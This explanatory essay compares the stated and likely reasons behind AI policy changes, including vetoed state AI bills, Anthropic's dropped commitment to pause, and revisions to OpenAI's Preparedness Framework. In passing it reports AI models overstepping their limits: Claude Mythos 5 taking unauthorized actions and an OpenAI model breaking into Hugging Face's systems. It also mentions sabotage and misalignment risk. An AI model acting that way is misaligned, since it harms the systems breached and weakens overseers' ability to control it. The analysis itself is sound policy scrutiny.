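President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other orders. He gave his reasons specific to AI three days later, in the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It described the earlier policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free from ideological bias.

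The new order directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and identify obstacles, but it did not name any requirement that had slowed a company down. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, although such a review would have been a sensible basis for deciding what to revoke.

The Republican Party's 2024 platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order on much the same grounds. Trump has also kept to this position. WilmerHale reports that AI executives met him in Washington in September 2026 to endorse a federal approach that favors industry self-regulation. This consistency makes it likely that he believes the stated reason, but it doesn't show that reporting test results was a serious burden, and the repeal order gave no estimate of the cost.

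| Measure | Stated reason | Type of objection | Alternative offered | Delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, vetoed October 2025 | Might ban minors from using chatbots | Too broad | SB 243 at once, and another bill in 2026 | Yes, SB 1119 in September 2026 |
| SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | Unfocused notices and broad restrictions | Too broad | By implication, a bill aimed at misuse | Partly, SB 947 in September 2026 |
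| HB 2094, vetoed March 2025 | Existing laws suffice; burden on innovation and small firms | Unnecessary and too costly | Virginia's safeguards for government AI | Already in place, but not for private companies |
| Biden's AI order, revoked January 2025 | Barrier to innovation; ideological bias | Too costly, and wrong in its aims | An action plan within 180 days | Yes, in July 2025, without the duty to report tests |

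Newsom cited innovation when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, Youngkin when he vetoed a bill on discrimination, and Trump when he revoked an order covering both. Its use against such different measures marks it as a stock reason. Newsom's objections in 2025 were narrower, and legislators could act on them.

Newsom had a chance to look consistent because legislators sent him second versions to sign, so the comparison doesn't show that he was the most honest of the three. Youngkin, a Republican, faced a closely divided legislature. Newsom is a Democrat in a state his party dominates, and Trump could cancel an order without a vote. The measures also differed in subject and wording. With three decision-makers and at least as many differences between them, several explanations will fit every case.

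### Does existing law already cover the harm?

Governors also use this argument against bills unrelated to AI. In the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), six of the first thirteen messages, on subjects from water supplies to methane, describe at least part of a bill as unnecessary, duplicative or redundant. The argument's use in an AI veto therefore reveals little about the governor's motive. Readers can easily check its merit by picking a harm that the bill would have addressed and looking for an existing rule or program that deals with it.

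Two of Newsom's messages on water show the difference. One bill would have made a state department account for climate change in its forecasts. Newsom replied that the department had already added such modeling, and he cited the report in which it had explained how. Another bill would have created a fund to help water suppliers remove PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. Newsom called it unnecessary because state agencies had worked on PFAS since 2012, but that work does not pay for a supplier's filters. (He also objected that the fund had no clear source of money, which is a better reason.)

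Youngkin listed areas of law, including discrimination, privacy and libel, without explaining how they would deal with the harms HB 2094 targeted. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and marks down graduates of women's colleges. Federal civil rights law already forbids hiring practices that disproportionately exclude women without a business need, so a rejected applicant could sue. But she would first have to suspect the software and find evidence of what it was doing. Existing law covered the harm but did much less to prevent or expose it, whereas HB 2094 would have required disclosure and planning before the employer rejected anyone.

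Laws also depend on enforcement. In April 2025, a month after Youngkin's veto, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects. The order weakened Youngkin's argument, though he may not have foreseen it and private lawsuits remained possible.

Newsom cited SB 243 as progress but did not claim that existing law was enough to protect children from chatbots, and SB 243 leaves clear gaps. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 1064 describes a test in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work. SB 243 would not stop a chatbot from giving a teenager that advice, or from encouraging an eating disorder, because its content rules cover suicide, self-harm and sexual material. General law may still give families a remedy. The parents of two teenagers who died by suicide have sued chatbot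 companies without AB 1064, but such lawsuits begin only after the harm.

### Will companies leave?

In 2024 OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Opponents of AB 1064 warned that companies would have to decide whether to keep operating in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported that companies were reminding California policymakers that other states wanted their investment and jobs.

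"Leaving" can mean moving a headquarters, moving jobs, or refusing to serve some customers, and a law rarely encourages all three. SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to obey it unless it stopped serving Californians. The threat to move offices is a weak argument against a law on chatbots. It is a better argument against SB 947, because an employer can escape at least some rules on firing by hiring people elsewhere.

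Companies' behavior since California passed its 2025 laws gives little support to the threat that they would leave the state. Less than a year after SB 53 and SB 243 became law, OpenAI was backing a stricter chatbot law, SB 1119, which it praised for combining strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". But OpenAI is only one company, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a start-up. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. Start-ups that gave up or never opened in California would also be much harder to notice than a famous company moving away.

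A more realistic danger is that companies will refuse to serve customers in the state. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi rather than comply with the state's age-verification law. A small company with few users in a state may find blocking them cheaper than complying, but California is a much larger market to give up.

Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, decided to ban minors from its chatbots even though AB 1064 never took effect (Bay City News, *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Its decision makes Newsom's prediction more plausible, since a company under pressure over children's safety did shut them out. It also means his veto did not preserve teenagers' access to one of the best-known products in the dispute. SB 1119 will be a better test of his prediction. The June version gave companies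 until July 2027 to meet its main requirements. If the new law avoids the fault Newsom found in AB 1064, most companies should still be serving Californian teenagers after that date.

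## Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic went back on its own promise, unlike most governors who veto a bill. In September 2023 it committed, in a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It removed that commitment on February 24, 2026, and published its reasons. Readers can compare those reasons with earlier versions of the policy and with what the company did over the next nine months.

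### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. Each one tied a dangerous capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and had hoped to define them later.

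In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the required safeguards in time. As a narrow exception, it could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Williams and Freund quote this exception in a footnote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

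The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. The original exception had required an imminent disaster, but now a less careful competitor was enough, and such competitors are common in this industry. Anthropic's changelog for the second version lists eleven notable changes but omits the wider exception. In it, the company described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

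Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, saying dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat steps. In May it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the danger from weapons came mainly from outside users getting past the filters. The reason is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

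### What changed in version 3.0

| | Version 1.0, 2023 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, 2024–25 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | Duty to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals are less careful | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | No exception needed, because the stricter safeguards are only recommendations |
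| If AI can automate AI research | No threshold | Written case that misalignment risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | One higher threshold, where a similar case is a recommendation to the industry |
| Regular public reports | None of this kind | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the executive responsible for the policy, and a channel for staff to report violations. It moved stronger security, meant to stop state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost, though this would not necessarily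 mean delaying a model until it had matched them.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which Anthropic thought likely when it rewrote the policy.

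### The company's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models arrive before such trials finish. This uncertainty explains well why the thresholds didn't persuade others to act, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic already applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, as it did with ASL-3 in May 2025.

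The company also blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety. It had expected governments to help by the time its models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone. Its description of the climate was fair for Washington in February 2026, a year after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, though Anthropic counted California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the policy's successes. If the climate was a decisive reason, the company should be willing to restore a firmer commitment once it improves.

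Anthropic cited the highest security level defined by the research organization RAND as an example of a safeguard that no single company could achieve. RAND considers that level "currently not possible". But the recommendations that replaced the old commitments call for security roughly one level lower. The old policy might eventually have required the highest level, but Anthropic had never defined its top safety levels. Even if a safeguard is impossible, a developer can keep a promise to pause, because it can always stop. The pause would be longer and more expensive, so this reason for dropping the commitment depends on whether a long pause would do more harm than good.

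Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The displacement argument depends on how much rivals would gain, but the policy gives no estimate of this. The argument also relies on Anthropic's own judgment that it is more careful than its rivals, which every developer has an interest in believing about itself.

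The October 2024 exception already covered careless rivals, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards once such a rival reached a threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi. The displacement argument is therefore a better reason to keep the earlier conditional promise than to remove it. Anthropic's partial answer is that it often can't tell what rivals have built or how well they protect it. An exception that depends on those facts would be hard to invoke honestly.

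Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This reason is stronger evidence of sincerity than the others, because a company inventing a cover story would be unlikely to choose one that casts doubt on its own safety findings. But an obvious remedy for that incentive is to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, and Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold.

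### Had staff called the promise binding?

Much of the anger in 2026 came from people who remembered how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. When a critic complained that it didn't specify when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses, who was tied so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

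Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, and that he had never claimed they could not move. The policy always allowed for revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had consistently described it as a weaker kind of commitment, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky did so.

The text supports the critics on what Anthropic promised. "We commit to pause" is plainly worded, and a right to amend a promise doesn't turn it into a forecast. An employer may be entitled to change its pension plan, but people who took the job for the pension still lose something when it does. Hubinger had also pointed to a commitment to work out, by the time the company reached ASL-3, what would halt training after that level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3.

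Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz approved of the company admitting the change in advance instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. Both still thought Anthropic should answer for breaking its word. Their complaint is a good reason to give the company's later promises less weight, but it doesn't show why the company changed the policy.

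### Timing and money

The timing is more relevant to motive. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had concluded its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher. But it found this ability "increasingly difficult" to rule out and was relying on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. If a model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

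The innocent explanation is that such a policy takes more than two weeks to rewrite, so the work must have begun before this particular difficulty arose. Anthropic had also volunteered a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served some of the same purpose as the written case. Still, the company was open about acting before the old rules became too demanding, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

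Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* states its criticism in its title, and Anthropic's own account fits that criticism. The company kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had introduced "at reasonable costs", and dropped commitments that might have delayed it by years. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

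That remark fits a commercial motive as well as a safety motive. A company that falls behind loses customers and, on Anthropic's theory, influence over how carefully others build AI. Almost anything that makes a pause more expensive for Anthropic's shareholders therefore also makes it look worse for Anthropic's mission. Employees could fully believe in the mission and never have to find out which motive they were acting on.

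Habryka also pointed out that the senior employees who had defended the policy were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions. Anthropic's staff already had a financial interest in the company's success when it made the promise in 2023, so their wealth alone can't explain the change. But they now have far more money at stake. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That much money is a reason to ask for better evidence of motive, and outsiders still have little.

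### Why two researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, at first had a "rather negative" view of version 3.0. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They also thought a real pause would have shown the world, as no report could, that the danger was serious. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worried that some might copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

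They became more positive after comparing the company's options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about the dangers. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

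Anthropic might have considered keeping its old promise to pause as the default and requiring the board and an outside reviewer to approve each exception. Version 3.0 contains a similar procedure. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the Risk Report.

Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic's efforts to win binding rules for everyone lagged behind its own argument about collective action. The company has since done more. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside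 companies, and would let the government block the training of dangerous models. These proposals fit the collective action argument, but publishing an essay takes little effort, and the company's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence of its commitment to binding rules.

Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because AI will bring great benefits. The first reason is the collective action problem again, with countries in place of companies. The second is a different argument, since it would apply even if everyone made a binding agreement to stop, and it received much less attention in February than the behavior of rivals did. Amodei added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

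### METR and the August risk report

The new Risk Reports were a large part of Williams and Freund's case for version 3.0. They were also meant to fix the incentive problem, because Anthropic could report candidly on what its models could do without fear of triggering an automatic pause. In November 2026 the testing organization METR published two reviews that tested this claim.

METR had access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found that the company had understated this acceleration. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,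 saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

A doubling matters because it is one way to cross the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. To cross it this way, AI progress must reach double the rate expected without substantial help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. This is demanding. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate means making it 81 times as effective in a year. METR's estimate didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because it covered well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns AI capabilities overall.

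On November 10, days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration supports the company's claim that it would be more candid once a threshold no longer forced it to pause, but the August report counts against that claim. The report might have been an honest mistake, because the acceleration is hard to measure and conditions were changing monthly. But Anthropic erred in the direction that suited it. It also made its declaration only after outsiders had examined the data, and in a document where a false statement can bring legal penalties.

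The reason given for the redactions is consistent with the collective action argument. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up would do harm. But a company could give the same reason to protect a trade secret, and readers of the public version can't tell which purpose a redaction serves. METR's access helped, since its staff could see enough to find fault with Anthropic's account. Within Anthropic, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the unredacted reports under version 3.0, and the company relied on employees to object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to only 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

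Williams and Freund had warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and METR's findings show that this was a serious weakness. Given those findings, trading the pause for more disclosure looks worse than it did in March, though still better than dropping the pause and disclosing nothing.

### Two pauses after the promise was gone

Although Anthropic had said it could not promise to pause, it voluntarily paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet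 set criteria before returning. This requirement is an if-then rule much like those in the old policy.

On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

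Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February warning about pausing alone. If Anthropic's closest rival was three months behind, six weeks would use up nearly half the lead. Anthropic could reply that the warning concerned pauses long enough to put a careless developer in front. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the argument never ruled out a promise to pause for a limited time.

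How much Anthropic gave up depends on what one measures. Amodei counts the six weeks lost on one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. That is only about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, because the company's other research continues during the delay. On this measure Anthropic has barely slowed down, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it would accept a pause that made it lose the lead.

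A less prominent part of the same announcement could matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment for now, and the company can end it.

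The delay also brought the company some benefits. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, less than two weeks after more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was calling the normal gap a pause. Outsiders can't rule that out. The staff transfers are better evidence of sincerity, because they are an expensive way to improve a company's image. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

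The delay is consistent with the revised policy. In April Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and by version 3.4 it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. But any company is free to pause, whereas under the old policy Anthropic was supposed to pause if it lacked safeguards and resume once they were ready. Anthropic now decides for itself when to pause and when it is satisfied enough to resume. Amodei hopes to "formalize" the company's recent steps over time, which would be a chance to turn some of them back into commitments.

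Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Neither pause clearly meets that description.

### What the successive versions reveal

A change of wording shows when a company gave something up, so readers can check whether its published reasons cover the change. Anthropic's reasons cover the pause and the stronger security, but not every change. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation. Neither the announcement nor the changelog explains why the threshold for entry-level research disappeared two weeks after the company had trouble ruling out that capability. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but not for version 3.0, where readers needed one most, although a complete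 rewrite would have been hard to follow in that form.

Successive versions can also show a pattern. Anthropic redefined its research threshold in February, April and July 2026, as its models got closer to it. In May it revised the threshold for novel biological weapons, from models that "significantly help" a capable team to models that can replace scarce experts, which looks like a higher bar. The company may have been learning what to measure, or it may have been moving each threshold as its models approached. The July definition favors the first explanation because it counts progress that the company expects as well as progress it has observed, and Anthropic relied on expected progress when it declared the threshold met in November. A company that only wanted to postpone that declaration would have had little reason to count expected progress.

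The published versions of the policy don't show which alternatives Anthropic considered, or whether anyone calculated how much revenue a pause would cost. Finding out would require drafts, board minutes and the advice of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board has to consult about changes to the policy. On the public evidence, Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. Its fear of less careful rivals seems sincere, since it has asked for rules that would bind itself as well. But that fear justified a conditional promise, which Anthropic had already made. What Anthropic stood to lose by keeping the promise probably explains much of the rest of its decision, and the company was more open about that than it would have needed to be if its stated reasons were only a pretext.

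A better test would be a case where the safety argument and the commercial argument support different decisions. The duty Anthropic kept, which applies when it is in the lead, covers such a case. If Anthropic had a highly capable model and no rival was close, stopping would still cost it money, but no careless developer would be there to take its place.

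## Safety commitments changed by OpenAI and Google

In February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles, a short public statement of how it would use AI. It published a blog post about its thinking but no list of changes. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework that April and attached a list of twelve changes. Anyone with a copy of the old text can check whether a company's explanation mentions every important change and whether each reason supports the change it is meant to explain.

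### What OpenAI listed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangerous abilities: cyberattacks, persuasion, acting without human direction, and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: cyberattacks, self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too.

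In the list, OpenAI openly explained some of the commitments it weakened. It wrote that it was giving safety drills lower priority because it preferred continuous adversarial testing. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second tier, for risks that need more research, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Anthropic gave no explanation when it dropped the same two risks in version 3.0 of its policy.

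### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that other policies deal with it. These include a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

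The first reason is more an assertion than an argument. A false story that swings an election might do great damage without killing anyone, and OpenAI could reasonably reserve its framework for deadlier risks. But a model that persuaded enough people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic could kill thousands, and OpenAI didn't explain why it ruled out such cases. It also added the five criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they don't independently support the removal. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, so at least one competitor thought the risk severe enough to track.

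The second reason relies on protections that apply after a model's release instead of before it. Under the 2023 framework, a high score for persuasion could block a release. A rule against political campaigning restricts what customers may do with a model already on sale, and investigators usually find an influence operation only after it has begun. Still, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed and mostly critical comparison of the two versions, agrees with removing persuasion, though it expresses some worry about models that manipulate or deceive.

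A year later, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists influence operations and election interference as risks. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had changed its mind, because the EU's code of practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that AI developers must assess, and OpenAI notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

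### Permission to follow a less careful rival

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

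OpenAI cites marginal risk, since its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's model offers the same help. That reason justifies the change, and OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival.

Even so, the last condition gives little protection on its own. Suppose a rival's model blocks 50 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 95 percent. OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause, partly because it might make OpenAI readier to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but doubts that the company would stay more protective than the rival.

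OpenAI disclosed this change, though in flattering terms. The list describes it as clarifying the company's "focus on marginal risk" and "maintaining responsible safeguards". The announcement states more plainly that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements".

### What the list left out

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained publicly in April 2025 that the list omitted a change to the testing of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and someone could use it to make a general model better at tasks such as designing toxins. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning only as an example of a test to run "if the weights will be released", which would let outsiders download the model.

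Adler was nearly right about the list. Its sixth entry covers how OpenAI draws out a model's full abilities in tests, but OpenAI describes the new text there as "more detail" and doesn't mention that the promise is now narrower.

A reasonable argument for the change is that an attacker who can reach a model only through OpenAI's website can't retrain it freely, so testing a retrained version would overstate the danger from that attacker. OpenAI acted consistently with this argument in August 2025, when it tested a version of a model fine-tuned for biological and cyber misuse before letting the public download the model. The main gap in the argument is theft, because anyone who stole the weights could retrain the model freely.

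OpenAI does not seem to have answered Adler's complaint about the list. A few days before the new framework came out, it had told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for tests based on fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods.

OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside audits. In the 2023 framework, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the test results. Under the 2025 version, it works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants this and if they are available. None of the twelve entries mentions this change.

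| Change in 2025 | In OpenAI's list? | Does the reason cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion no longer tracked | Yes | Partly; OpenAI asserts that the harm is not severe enough |
| Nuclear and radiological risks moved to research | Yes | Yes, for nuclear weapons; less clearly for radiological ones |
| Safeguards may follow a less careful rival | Yes, as a clarification | Yes, if the four conditions hold |
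| Fine-tuned versions tested only in some cases | Only as "more detail" | No reason given |
| Outside audits at OpenAI's discretion | No | No reason given |
| New safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company | No | No reason given, but this is an improvement |

### Reasons for a change and reasons for silence

The argument about attackers without access to the weights might justify narrowing the tests, but not leaving the change off the list. OpenAI could have explained the change in a sentence, and critics often treat such an omission as proof that the change was indefensible.

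According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had already been ignoring its promises on fine-tuned versions and outside audits. This may be why it did not list their removal, which might have led readers to ask whether it had ever kept them. If so, the omission had little to do with the merits of the change and hid a past failure rather than a new plan. The new text would then be weaker but more honest about what OpenAI was doing.

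The omissions might also be innocent. OpenAI introduced its list with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. The list also leaves out an improvement that a company selecting entries purely to look good would have put near the top. The 2023 framework had one sentence on misaligned models, while the new one requires safeguards against them for some large-scale uses inside OpenAI.

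The pattern of omissions matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a revision makes 20 changes, 8 of which weaken a promise, and the person listing them forgets some at random. If one change is missing, the chance that it is a weakening is 40 percent, so a single omission proves little. If four are missing, the chance that all four are weakenings is only 1.4 percent. But critics mostly look for weakenings, so they could easily find four and not notice that the list also left out several improvements.

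An omission is more likely to be an oversight when the document is long, the change is small, or the list covers the same subject under another heading. All three apply to some extent to the fine-tuning change, which is a few words in brackets in a 21-page document. The loss of guaranteed audits is harder to overlook. A company's response after someone points out the gap is also evidence, because adding a line to a list takes almost no effort. OpenAI's list still has twelve entries, and none describes either change as a reduction. At least since Adler's complaint, leaving out the fine-tuning change looks more like a choice than a mistake, although companies don't always correct old documents.

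### The framework meets its first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply the framework's strictest rules in August 2026, when it found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A different OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on August 28.

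Four days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It relied on the framework's ordinary standard, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and did not invoke the clause on rivals. OpenAI does not appear to have announced using the clause in any other case either. Because using it requires a public announcement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not formally used it.

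Rivals could still have influenced the decision in another way. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" under the framework, including competitors' dangerous models and their safeguards. This comparison is part of the ordinary standard, so OpenAI could set a lower bar because of a careless rival without meeting the four conditions or telling anyone. Nothing public suggests that it did so with Astra, but the promised announcement would not necessarily reveal every case in which rivals led OpenAI to lower the bar.

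OpenAI's record on two other parts of the framework is weaker. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it released Astra on September 3 under the old thresholds. The framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that it complied, since it paused, strengthened its safeguards and then went ahead. But smaller-scale work continued after the first two weeks, and OpenAI described the required safeguards in the same post in which it declared them sufficient, so outsiders had no standard set in advance to hold it to.

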